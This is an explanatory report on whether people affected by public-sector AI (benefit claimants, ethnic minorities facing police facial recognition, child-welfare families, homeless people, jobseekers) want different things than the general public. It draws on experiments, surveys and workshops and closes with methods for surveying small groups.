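If claimants answered less carefully, that would explain only a small part of the difference over speed. Careless answers make every feature look less important, so they would shrink the weights on speed and errors by about the same proportion. Even if carelessness explained the whole 9% difference over errors, claimants would still give speed about 45% less weight. Comparing subgroups in a conjoint experiment needs care for other reasons too, but the method is unlikely to explain such a large difference over speed.

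It is less obvious why claimants, who are waiting for the money, care less about speed. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care more about things the experiment didn't include. A claimant might, for example, want to know the reason for a refusal or be able to reach somebody by phone. Some may also distrust quick decisions because the agency reversed one in the past and asked for the money back. The experiments didn't test any of these explanations.

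### What each group thought the other wanted

An agency might ask other people to imagine what claimants want instead of surveying claimants. To test how well this works, Dong and colleagues asked claimants and non-claimants to answer from each other's point of view, then subtracted each group's real average answer from the other group's guesses. They call the difference a bias.

In the first US study, claimants were 5.9 points less willing to accept AI than non-claimants. Non-claimants who took the claimants' point of view overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. They saw almost no difference between the groups, as their answers were only 0.5 points higher than those of non-claimants speaking for themselves.

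US claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.8 points. Their guesses put non-claimants only 1.1 points above claimants, so they too missed most of the gap between the groups. The results are too imprecise to show which group judged the other more accurately. Dong and colleagues describe the US asymmetry as small, which may still overstate it.

The British study offered participants a 3p bonus for each answer within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, so they recognised only 1.5 points of the 5.7-point gap between the groups. Claimants recognised 4.8 points of the gap, and their error of 0.9 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

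For both studies, the table shows how many points more favourable to AI each group of participants was than claimants answering for themselves.

| Participants | Answering for themselves | Taking the other group's view |
|---|---|---|
| US claimants | 0 | +1.1 |
| US non-claimants | +5.9 | +6.4 |
| UK claimants | 0 | +4.8 |
| UK non-claimants | +5.7 | +4.2 |

The bonus was a weak incentive because it could add at most 60p to a payment of £1.60. Where the two groups differed by less than 5 points, a non-claimant who reported the average non-claimant view would have earned it anyway. The smaller British error doesn't show that payment helped, because the country, the benefit and the trade-offs also changed.

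Of the three predictions Dong and colleagues registered in advance for the British study, only the prediction that non-claimants would do badly succeeded. It is less certain that claimants really do better. The British errors of 4.2 and 0.9 points differ by 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points once the uncertainty in both groups' own answers is included. Claimants probably understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them, but the study falls just short of establishing this.

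Descriptions of the finding have varied in strength. An earlier version of the paper, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), said that non-claimants "show no insights" into what claimants want. It also warned that the first US study was not preregistered and that readers should treat its analyses as exploratory. The published article says more cautiously that claimants' estimates are closer to the truth. A summary of Dong's March 2026 lecture, Universiteit Leiden's *How False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2026), credits claimants with a "much better understanding" of the other side, which the US results don't justify.

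In the conjoint experiment, non-claimants gave speed more weight when taking the claimants' view than when speaking for themselves. Averaged over the five levels in the earlier table, a shorter wait raised a program's chances by about 6 points among claimants, 12 among non-claimants speaking for themselves, and 14 among non-claimants taking the claimants' view. Perhaps the non-claimants reasoned that anyone who needs a benefit must need it quickly. An official who sped up decisions to help claimants could easily be overestimating how much they value speed in the same way.

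In that experiment, claimants underestimated the weight non-claimants gave to accuracy by 8.0 points, almost as much as non-claimants overestimated claimants' interest in speed (8.2 points). Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' interest in accuracy by 4.9 points, while claimants' 1.8-point error about speed was not statistically significant. Non-claimants therefore did slightly worse overall. The statistical tests treat the five levels of each feature as the data, so they give little indication of how much the errors would vary from one sample of people to another.

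In the British study, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants made more accurate predictions if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a current claimant, or thought they were likely to claim in the near future. But only 371 non-claimants made predictions. If half of them knew a claimant, the comparison between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect that cut the 4.2-point error in half. The result is a reason not to assume that an official who once claimed benefits can speak for current claimants, but it doesn't show that such experience is useless.

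### "You" and "someone else"

Claimants answering for themselves read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read "Someone else in your city is applying for a social benefit". People may be more cautious when their own money is at stake. If so, the gap between the groups could come from the wording, and non-claimants might answer as claimants do if they had to apply themselves.

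The first US study allows a check on this, because participants who took the other group's point of view also read that group's wording. Non-claimants were 6.4 points keener on AI than claimants among people who read "you", and 4.8 points keener among those who read "someone else". The gap is therefore about the same size when both groups read the same words, so the wording is unlikely to explain it.

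These comparisons use the same figures that Dong and colleagues present as errors of prediction, but the same figure can't measure both a difference between the groups' own preferences and an error in predicting what claimants want. A non-claimant who read "you are applying" may have said what they would want for themselves. In that case the 6.4 points confirm that the groups differ, but they aren't a prediction error, because the participant wasn't predicting anything. If the participant was instead guessing what claimants want, the 6.4 points are an error and the wording might still matter.

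The bonus in the British study gave people a clear reason to predict the other group's answers, so that study is better evidence on how well the groups understand each other. The American study is better evidence on whether the wording matters. A new experiment could separate these two issues by asking every participant what they would want for their own claim, what they would want for a stranger's, and what they think the average claimant would say.

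### Appeals and trust in government

In the British study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that a claimant unhappy with the AI program's decision could appeal to a public servant. Agencies often make the same point in response to criticism of automated decisions. The participants believed that claimants could appeal, but being told this made no significant difference to how they rated AI against staff. The estimated effect was a third the size of the gap between claimants and non-claimants, and the true effect could easily be zero. The Max Planck Society says in its press release that mentioning an appeal slightly increased trust in AI, which is more than the published figures support.

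A sentence about appeals is a weak substitute for a real appeals system because it omits how long an appeal takes, how often people win, and whether they receive any money in the meantime. A claimant who knows that the agency will restore payment within two days might well accept more errors than one who has to wait six months for a tribunal. So the finding suggests that an agency can't win people over just by announcing a right of appeal, but it leaves open whether a good appeals system would.

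For each trade-off, British participants also said whether their trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced public servants with that AI program. The less they wanted the program, the more trust they expected to lose, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants (1 would be a perfect match). In both groups, expected changes in trust correlated more strongly with errors (about 0.4) than with speed (about 0.2).

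The very high correlations may be partly due to the format. People answered the two questions back to back, 20 times, and those who had just rejected a program probably felt some pressure to say it would lower their trust. They were also guessing how they would react in the future. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how trust changes when a government discloses how well its system performs, and that news about people harmed by mistakes may also affect trust. After Robodebt, people could read about individual victims, which may affect trust more than an error rate does.

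### Evidence from other surveys

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments by late 2026, and the lecture that March presented the same data. The Max Planck Society says a follow-up in Denmark will use the national statistics office's infrastructure to reach vulnerable groups, which could avoid some of the problems of an online panel. The project covers public administration more broadly, so it may not test the same trade-offs.

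The people a programme serves sometimes agree with others about its faults. Gaduh, Hanna and Olken (2023), in *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*, asked people in Indonesia to weigh more generous aid against losses to corruption and fraud. Respondents would accept $2 of extra losses to get another $1 to beneficiaries, and beneficiaries and the officials who ran the programmes gave similar answers. The survey wasn't about AI, and officials who work on a programme may understand its users better than the average taxpayer does. Still, the result is a reason to check whether groups disagree before assuming that they do.

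The closest independent evidence on speed and accuracy comes from Britain. In *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,093 current and former Universal Credit claimants through the pollster YouGov. Participants imagined that they had reported a change in their circumstances, then chose between a decision within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of an error in their payment and a decision after a month with a "very low" chance. They preferred the slower decision by 56% to 44%.

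This fits the finding that claimants care more about accuracy than speed, but the survey didn't mention AI or include people who had never claimed, so it can't confirm that the groups differ. An error in a payment is also less serious than having a whole claim refused. The researchers weighted the answers to match the age, sex, class, region and education of all British adults. Universal Credit claimants have a different profile, so the true split among them might be somewhat different.

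Claimants in the survey also disagreed with each other. Among people whose health or disability limited them a lot, 62% chose the slower and more accurate decision, compared with 52% of those it didn't limit. White claimants favoured it by 58% to 42%, while claimants from ethnic minorities split almost evenly, with 49% for the slower decision and 51% for the faster one. Both differences remained when Tomlinson and colleagues took account of other characteristics. The 10-point difference by disability is in the share of people choosing an option, so it isn't directly comparable with the gap of about 6 points on Dong and colleagues' rating scale.

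Claimants had a clearer preference about discretion, which Dong and colleagues didn't ask about. Tomlinson and colleagues described a claimant called Sarah who had missed an appointment and explained why. Only 32% thought her adviser should cut her benefit to treat everyone the same, while 68% preferred the adviser to use discretion and let her off. Some may just have wanted Sarah to keep her money, since the flexible option was also the lenient one. But if claimants do value discretion this highly, it could help explain why they were wary of an AI program even when it was as fast and accurate as a public servant.

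## Do other public services show the same divide?

Policing shows a similar divide. The groups with the most reason to fear a false match from facial recognition worry about it more than the general public does. In child welfare, homelessness and employment services, most of the evidence comes from workshops and interviews, which show what people object to but not how far their views differ from the general public's. Unlike the claimant experiments, none of these studies asked both the people affected and the general public to make the same trade-off.

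### Police facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to compare a face caught on camera with stored images. A false match can lead officers to stop or accuse the wrong person. *How do people feel about AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents about this and seven other uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science.

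Among the public as a whole, 91% said police facial recognition was beneficial, and 39% were fairly or very concerned about it. Concern rose to 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents. These differences have little effect on the national figure. If Black people make up about 4% of adults, excluding them would lower overall concern only from 39% to 38%.

Since 91% and 39% add up to 130%, at least 30% of the public must have found the technology both beneficial and worrying. People can worry about the technology without opposing it, so an agency can't tell from these answers how many people want the cameras switched off.

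The groups differed less over specific worries, which respondents chose from a list. The risk of false accusations worried 62% of Black people and 61% of Asian people, against 54% of the public. (The report's summary gives slightly higher figures for the first two groups, 66% and 62%.) Police relying too much on the technology worried 66% of Black people, 58% of Asian people and 57% of the public. Perhaps Black respondents have much the same worries as other people but feel them more strongly, which choosing from a list wouldn't show.

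Ethnicity is also only a stand-in for being affected. The researchers asked about direct experience of chatbots but not of the other uses, because people would struggle to say whether they had encountered them. So the survey can't compare people a camera has wrongly flagged with everyone else.

Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. When the Ada Lovelace Institute's team controlled for factors including age, income, education and general views on technology, they found no statistically significant difference between Black and other respondents in how they balanced benefits against concerns. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, analysed the same survey with different controls and found that Black and Asian people saw less benefit in police facial recognition. Controlling for general views on technology may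 have hidden part of the difference in the first analysis, because people who have had bad experiences with technology are likely to view it less favourably in general.

A second survey also found differences between ethnic groups. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, commissioned by the Home Office, with extra recruits from ethnic minorities. Overall, 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. Black respondents were significantly more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area where police were using live facial recognition.

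Some opposition weakens when the question is more specific. About 8% of respondents said police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects. When the survey then listed particular crimes, 54% of those people accepted it for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence.

Graduates were also more likely to oppose the technology, though they have no obvious reason to expect more false matches than other people. Attitudes also vary with political outlook. Sippy and colleagues gave each use of AI a net score from −3 to 3 by subtracting people's rating of their concern from their rating of its benefit. The table compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian.

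| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

These two uses divided people politically more than almost any of the others, though the link between politics and opinion was fairly weak once the researchers allowed for age, income, ethnicity and similar factors. People with no personal stake in such systems can evidently disagree about them. An agency that finds a gap between an affected group and everyone else should check whether the two groups differ in politics before attributing the whole gap to experience of the system.

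### Welfare AI and people on low incomes

Only 18% of the public had heard that governments use AI to assess eligibility for benefits, the lowest figure for any of the eight uses surveyed, compared with 90% for police facial recognition. About 47% thought it beneficial and 59% were concerned. Concern was up from 44% in the survey two years earlier, but the rise is only indicative because the later survey added Northern Ireland and recruited a different mix of people.

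Most respondents were therefore judging a system they had just learned about. Their top worries, each chosen by 60%, were that staff would rely on the technology over their own judgement and that it would fail to account for individual differences. They chose speed most often as a benefit, at 52%, while only 23% expected AI to be more accurate than welfare officers. The public sees roughly the same trade-off that the claimant experiments tested.

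Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about welfare AI. The report doesn't give separate results for benefit claimants. Its closest substitute is a low-income group, with a household income of £1,500 a month or less after adjusting for household size. Many people in that group don't claim benefits, and some claimants have higher incomes.

People on low incomes were more likely to feel that their concerns outweighed the benefits for most of the eight uses, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, digital skills and other differences. Slightly more of them felt uncomfortable about AI making decisions that affect their lives (68%, against 63% of the public). *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, the research organisation that ran the fieldwork, adds that people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds were more likely to feel that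 AI reinforced existing inequalities.

Sippy and colleagues say that people from low-income backgrounds worry more about all eight uses. This is true of most of the uses, but not of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the main report, 42% of people on low incomes were concerned about these models, compared with 47% of the public.

### Why the survey reached only 198 Black people

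The researchers could report these groups separately because they oversampled, recruiting more people from small groups than a proportional sample would include. They had learned from their first survey, in 2022–23, that voices were "getting lost within a nationally representative framing", as Modhvadia says in *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation with the same title as the report.

A 2019 British survey of facial recognition included too few people from minority ethnic groups to compare those groups with each other. The pollster YouGov questioned 4,109 adults, but only 236 of them came from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic groups combined, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. That is enough for one rough figure covering all of these groups.

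For the 2024 survey, the researchers used NatCen's standing panel, whose members were picked at random and invited to join. They invited 5,650 members to take the survey, and 62% did. The final sample included 433 Asian people, 198 Black people, 1,319 people on low incomes and 962 with low digital skills, and many people belonged to more than one of these groups. The researchers weighted the answers so that each group counted in the national figures in proportion to its share of the population.

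The researchers had wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group, which would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But the panel had only 353 Black members, so it could not have met the target even if all of them had replied. The researchers invited them all, and 198 (56%) replied. At that rate, the panel would have needed almost 680 Black members to reach 380 responses.

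With 198 people, the margin of error is about 7 points. The 18-point gap over facial recognition is far too large to be due to chance, but a 5-point gap could be. The sample is also much too small to show whether, for example, Black people on low incomes differ from Black people on high incomes. Even the larger Asian group combines Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese respondents, whose dealings with the police may be very different.

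The researchers think the survey also underrepresents people with few digital skills, even though it interviewed 222 people by telephone. This is because it recruited digitally excluded people by how often they used the internet rather than by what they could do online.

### Parents and child-welfare risk scores

Several US states use predictive models to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. A typical model uses government records, such as earlier reports about a family, to estimate the chance of a later event that stands in for abuse, because abuse is hard to observe directly. Staff see the estimate and decide what to do.

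Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* with 83 people, including families involved in the child-welfare system, employees of child-welfare agencies and outside service providers. The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to a page of the same title by Toi Āria, one of the organisations that ran them. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system.

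Participants' reactions depended on what the agency would do with a score and how it talked about the score. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), a presentation of the findings, reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw the offer as a threat when it told a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. Perhaps they wanted no such tool at all, or perhaps they just thought mentioning it was a cruel way to open a conversation. An agency that kept quiet about the tool would avoid the bad reaction but leave families unable to challenge the tool.

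In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether agencies should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about current models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

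Those numbers don't describe parents in general, because they combine parents with staff, and several people were both. The researchers also recruited about a third of the participants through an organisation that trains parents as advocates, who probably have firmer views than most. The workshops do show why critics objected. Participants feared the models would lead agencies to investigate more families, especially poor and Black ones, without giving them more help. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for support, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. She said parents would now have to fight a computer system as well as the agency.

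Participants would welcome a faster system if it closed cases sooner, but not if it let the agency open more of them. A survey that measured only whether people value speed would miss this distinction.

In child welfare, what parents want may not be what everyone affected wants. Both kinds of mistake fall on families, since a needless investigation harms parents and children, while a missed case of abuse harms a child. The study by Stapleton and colleagues excluded under-18s and included only one former foster child and one adoptee, and they acknowledge that such people may see things differently.

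### Homeless people and housing scores

In one US county, an algorithm helps decide which homeless people get housing first. It uses a person's records to predict how likely each of three events is over the next year: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, and a jail booking. It turns the predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores get higher priority.

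Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about this system for *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*. Five were homeless at the time, seven had been homeless before, four worked for the county and five worked for non-profit services. The researchers used comic strips to explain each design choice, which helped people who had trouble reading or knew nothing about AI. Sessions lasted nearly two hours on average.

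Some participants objected to what the score measures. A formerly homeless person thought it favoured people "causing problems for others in society" over those suffering quietly. A service provider similarly said that the three predictions seemed to track costs to public institutions more than harm to people. If two people are equally ill but one avoids hospitals after a bad experience, the algorithm may give that person a lower score and a longer wait. Adjusting a threshold can't fix this, because the score itself leaves out part of what matters.

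Others rejected ranking people at all and wanted the county to provide more housing. The county had room for fewer than half of those who needed it. With so few homes, any mistake that moves one person down the list moves someone else up, so the sharpest conflicts of interest may be among homeless people rather than between them and the public. The study didn't include the public, so it can't test this.

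Participants also felt they had lost influence. The county used to rely on a questionnaire, and service providers could discuss the questions with officials at least once a year. Those conversations stopped after the county adopted the algorithm. But the questionnaire had faults too, such as asking applicants whether they had exchanged sex for money. The county switched partly to spare people such questions, which suggests that returning to the old system wouldn't satisfy everyone either.

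### Jobseekers and profiling

Employment services in several European countries use profiling tools to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. The Dutch tool predicts whether somebody will find a job within 12 months, and this prediction determines who automatically gets an appointment with a counsellor. Austria developed a tool that sorted people by their prospects and indicated who should receive money for retraining, but the data protection authority blocked its national launch.

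For *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (2022), Scott, Wang and colleagues ran a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees, and showed them a translated version of the Dutch tool. Most didn't object to profiling, as long as the service used it to guide people rather than pressure them or deny them resources. One said that a low score might make them give up, while another said they could learn from it.

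This partly contradicts the idea that affected people are warier of AI. But most of the group assumed that the tool would work like the skills assessments they had taken before, so they were approving of something gentler than the Austrian system. The employment service had also paid for the training course they were taking, and jobseekers whose applications for funding it had refused might have been less relaxed.

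The participants cared a great deal about contact with a person. They valued counsellors who took time to get to know them, and doubted that a computer could judge personality. Yet they also complained about staff. One woman said staff had made her stand outside the door during an appointment.

Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee much independent judgement. In Poland, which profiled jobseekers from 2014 to 2019, staff accepted the computer's profile in 99.4% of cases, according to official statistics that Scott and colleagues cite. Jobseekers had no right to appeal against their profile. Those who refused profiling lost their unemployed status and, with it, their access to public healthcare.

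### How common are these objections?

Interviews are good for discovering objections, but they don't reliably show how common each one is. If 20% of homeless people held a particular objection, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen interviewees held it. An objection held by 80% would almost certainly come up too. A researcher who reports that "some participants" raised an issue may therefore be describing a minority view or a very common one.

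Unanimous answers are more informative. All the participants in the homelessness study wanted regular opportunities to give feedback. If the 12 who had experienced homelessness were a random sample, this would imply that at least about three-quarters of people with that experience wanted the same. But the sample wasn't random, because county workers and service providers helped recruit them, and people already in touch with services may be keener than others to talk to those services.

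Surveys, by contrast, can count answers, but only to the questions on the form. The British surveys covered speed, accuracy, discrimination and privacy. A survey like these would probably not reveal that a housing score favours people who cost the county money, unless someone had already raised the issue in an interview.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, published up to early 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys and only 8.4% used interviews. The review recorded whether each study focused on the general public or on experts, with no obvious category for people subject to an AI system. Just 21 of the works concerned public administration.

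Newer surveys don't necessarily fill the gap. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 about three topics, including policing. Participants chose between regulations with different aims and enforcers, and tended to prefer safety to innovation. The preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. A highly educated, well-paid elite cared less about safety than everyone else did.

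Those comparisons are close to the question but don't answer it. People can expect AI to affect them without ever having been stopped by police because of a false match, and an office worker worried about losing a job could give the same answer as somebody on a police watchlist. Lundgren and Tallberg report no separate results for people whom police systems have already flagged. Their survey is also about how governments should regulate AI, not how a public agency should set up its own tools.

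### When affected groups are keener on AI

Black and Asian people in Britain are not warier of AI in general. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 80% of each group thought large language models were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Both groups were also more likely than average to see benefits in mental health chatbots, driverless cars and care robots. Asian people were less concerned about care robots (49%, compared with 58% of the public).

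So an agency can't assume that a group that dislikes one system will dislike another. If a council used the facial recognition figures to predict that Black residents would be suspicious of a chatbot that answers housing questions, it could easily be wrong.

Some affected people distrust officials at least as much as software. In the child-welfare workshops, 26 participants said they didn't trust the agency to make unbiased decisions, and only one said they did. Fewer participants, 19, doubted that the models would improve outcomes, though the two questions differ too much to compare strictly. A few participants thought a model with the right data could remove some of the caseworkers' personal bias, even if it couldn't fix the whole system.

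The reports on the two British surveys don't show whether people would rather have an officer do the same job without the software. A Black respondent who worries about facial recognition may worry just as much about an officer picking out a face from CCTV footage by eye. The Home Office did ask people how far they trusted the police, and in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey 39% of the public expected AI to be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate. In two of the claimant experiments, participants did have to weigh AI against a public servant.

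In other cases, the groups expected to disagree hardly differ. County workers and service providers in the homelessness study shared many of the homeless participants' complaints and also wanted a say after the algorithm's launch. The main division seemed to be between the people who dealt with the system every day and those who had designed it and chosen its aims. That fits the Indonesian survey, in which beneficiaries and local officials gave similar answers about corruption.

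### What predicts a divide?

Affected people might be warier than others because they suffer more from a system's errors, because the agency has treated them badly before, or because they have little power to contest its decisions. The evidence is strongest for past treatment. In the Home Office's survey, people who trusted the police less were much less likely to support facial recognition.

| Trust in the police | People | Support police facial recognition |
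|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about child welfare from their workshops, and Biały and colleagues found in a review that trust in an institution can act as a proxy for confidence in its AI. But trust doesn't directly measure how an institution has treated someone. A person may distrust the police because of a bad experience, a friend's experience, the news or their politics. Even among people with no trust in the police at all, only 39% opposed facial recognition.

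Another survey result hints that people are reacting to the police as well as the software. Only 1% said it was never acceptable for police to run a suspect's picture through a database after a crime. But 11% said the same about an officer stopping somebody in the street and checking their face with a phone, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to give that answer. Both uses match a face against police images, but in the second an officer first has to choose whom to stop.

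Exposure to errors could explain why Black and Asian people worry about facial recognition but welcome language models. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research showing that some facial analysis software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. But the same groups may also have worse experiences of the police, so the British figures fit both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need a system that makes more mistakes about a group with no particular grievance against the agency, or one that is equally accurate for a group that has such a grievance.

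The evidence on power to contest is weaker. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% of the public said a procedure for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable. But the British claimant experiment found no significant effect from telling people that an appeal existed. People may like the idea of an appeal when asked about it in a survey, but give it little weight when they also have to consider delays and wrongful refusals. The Polish jobseekers and the homeless people had little power to challenge a score, but neither study compared them with people who had more.

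How the agency uses a score also seems to matter. The families in the child-welfare workshops accepted home visits, and the jobseekers accepted profiling that led to advice. Some of Stapleton and colleagues' participants suggested using risk models to direct money and services to families, though others feared that asking for help would bring more surveillance. If this pattern holds more widely, a divide is most likely where a distrusted agency uses a score to punish people or refuse them something, and should be smaller where a high score leads to an offer of help that people can safely turn down.

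## How can an agency find out what affected people want?

An agency can ask affected people directly, but an ordinary national survey includes too few of them to measure their views precisely. For example, a random sample of 1,000 adults might include 200 benefit claimants. On a question that splits opinion roughly in half, the margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people asked. That is about 3 points for the whole sample, 3.5 for the 800 non-claimants and 7 for the claimants.

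The gap between the groups is less certain than either group's figure, because chance affects both. Its margin of error is √(6.9² + 3.5²), or about 8 points. If 45% of claimants and 52% of non-claimants in the survey approve of a system, the 7-point gap is within that margin, so the two groups' true approval rates could be equal.

### Recruiting more claimants

Oversampling claimants gives a more precise estimate of what they want. The table shows the margins of error for three samples, assuming claimants are 20% of the population.

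| Sample | Claimants' figure | Gap between groups | National figure, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claimants, 800 non-claimants | 6.9 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 500 claimants, 500 non-claimants | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 500 claimants, 800 non-claimants | 4.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

Without oversampling, the agency would have to survey 2,500 people to find 500 claimants.

Weighting stops the extra claimants from distorting the national figure. If 40% of claimants and 60% of non-claimants approve, a half-and-half sample shows 50% approval. The analyst counts each claimant as 0.4 of a person and each non-claimant as 1.6, which restores the 20/80 split and gives the correct figure of 56%. The national figure is a little less precise, as the second row shows, because the agency has interviewed fewer non-claimants, who make up most of the country.

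The number of people an agency needs also depends on the type of question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in a yes/no answer, it would need about 1,570 people in each group. Ratings carry more information, so they require fewer people. If ratings vary as much as in Dong and colleagues' British experiment, about 400 people in each group would be enough to detect the 5.7-point gap they found on a 100-point scale.

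Polling organisations that run standing panels can oversample in advance. Pew Research Center (2023), a large American pollster, recruited extra Hispanic adults in 2019, Black adults in 2022 and Asian adults in 2023. A panel can still run short, as the British one did when it had too few Black members to meet the researchers' target. A benefits agency has an advantage because it can draw a random sample from its own list of claimants. But claimants may worry that a critical answer will affect their benefits, so it would be wise to let independent researchers run the survey and hold the responses.

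Margins of error cover only random sampling error. Online panels that anyone can join also attract people who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully, a problem that Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) calls one of the most urgent in such polling. These bogus respondents distort results most for small groups. Suppose 950 of 1,000 respondents are honest, including 190 benefit claimants, and the other 50 answer at random. About 25 of the 50 will say they claim benefits, so they make up 12% of the apparent claimants but only 3% of the apparent non-claimants. If only 5% of honest respondents claimed the benefit, about a third of the apparent claimants would be bogus.

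Screening survey respondents can make the results better or worse. Pew tested three methods and found that matching respondents to voter records made the results less accurate because it removed genuine people. In Britain, Dong and colleagues used a simpler check. They asked participants the same question about Universal Credit on the recruitment site and in the survey, and dropped anyone whose answers contradicted each other. Someone answering at random would still pass half the time.

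### Estimating small groups with a model

An agency whose existing survey includes few claimants may try multilevel regression with poststratification. A statistical model predicts people's answers from characteristics such as age, region and claimant status. In the poststratification step, the analyst then weights the predictions by the number of people of each type in the population.

The model treats small groups cautiously by mixing a group's own answers with what it would expect from similar people:

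estimate = *w* × group's average + (1 − *w*) × expected average

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of respondents in the group, *σ* is the spread of individual answers, and *τ* is how far groups typically differ from the model's predictions.

Suppose ten disabled claimants in one region rate a system 30 out of 100 on average, and the model predicts 50. With the British experiment's spread of 28.7 and a *τ* of 6, *w* is 0.30 and the estimate is 44. With 200 respondents and the same average rating, *w* would be 0.90 and the estimate 32.

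This caution is usually sensible, because an average of ten answers has a margin of error of about 18 points, so many surprising results are flukes. But if these claimants really are that unhappy, the model's estimate will miss most of the difference. Unusual views are hardest to detect this way in the groups the agency has the least information about.

The method can correct for a very unrepresentative sample under the right conditions. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015) used a poll of Xbox users, 93% of them men, to forecast the 2012 US presidential election, and its forecast was close to leading ones. The poll had about 345,000 respondents, which included enough of even the rare types of user to learn from, and it recorded characteristics that predict votes well, such as party. An agency can't learn what homeless claimants think from a survey that reached none.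 The agency also needs population counts that separate claimants from non-claimants, which would probably have to come from its own records.

### Ratings and forced choices

Ratings can show whether people find a system acceptable. But two people with the same opinion may use the scale differently, and respondents can say they want both speed and accuracy without giving anything up. A forced choice between a faster system and a more accurate one makes them decide which matters more. However, somebody who objects to both options still has to pick one, so 70% of claimants may choose a program that most of them would refuse if they could. Adding the option of keeping the present system would reveal this.

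The question should also say what the AI is for. In 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, asked people to choose between pairs of AI uses. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that the use generally influenced people more than the risks or benefits attached to it. They were particularly positive about AI that identifies people in need of financial support, and averse to AI that assesses whether someone will fail to repay a loan. If a question asks only about "AI in the benefits system", support could therefore depend on whether people imagine the AI finding families who are missing out or checking for fraud.

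### Comparing groups in a conjoint experiment

Researchers usually report the results of a conjoint experiment as the effect of changing one feature from a reference level to another, averaged over all the other features. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, warn against comparing these effects between groups because the groups may already disagree about the reference level. The comparison then mixes that disagreement with their views of the alternative.

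In this invented experiment, people choose between pairs of systems with different decision-makers. The table shows the marginal mean for each feature, which is how often each group picked a system with that feature.

| Who decides | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60% | 50% |
| AI, checked by staff | 55% | 55% |
| AI alone | 35% | 45% |

Claimants and non-claimants like checked AI equally, at 55%. But if the researcher uses staff as the reference level, checked AI has an effect of −5 points among claimants and +5 among non-claimants, so claimants seem to like it less. If the reference level is AI alone, the effects are +20 and +10, so claimants seem to like it more. Leeper and colleagues recommend also reporting marginal means, which don't depend on the reference level.

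The choice of baseline affects the finding that speed matters about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants. Dong and colleagues measured every effect against a program that saved no time. Much of the difference comes from the effect of a 10% shorter wait, which raised support by only 1 point among claimants but by 6 among non-claimants. Compared with a 10% shorter wait, larger time savings raised support by an average of 6.5 points among claimants and 8 among non-claimants, so the effect was only about a fifth smaller for claimants.

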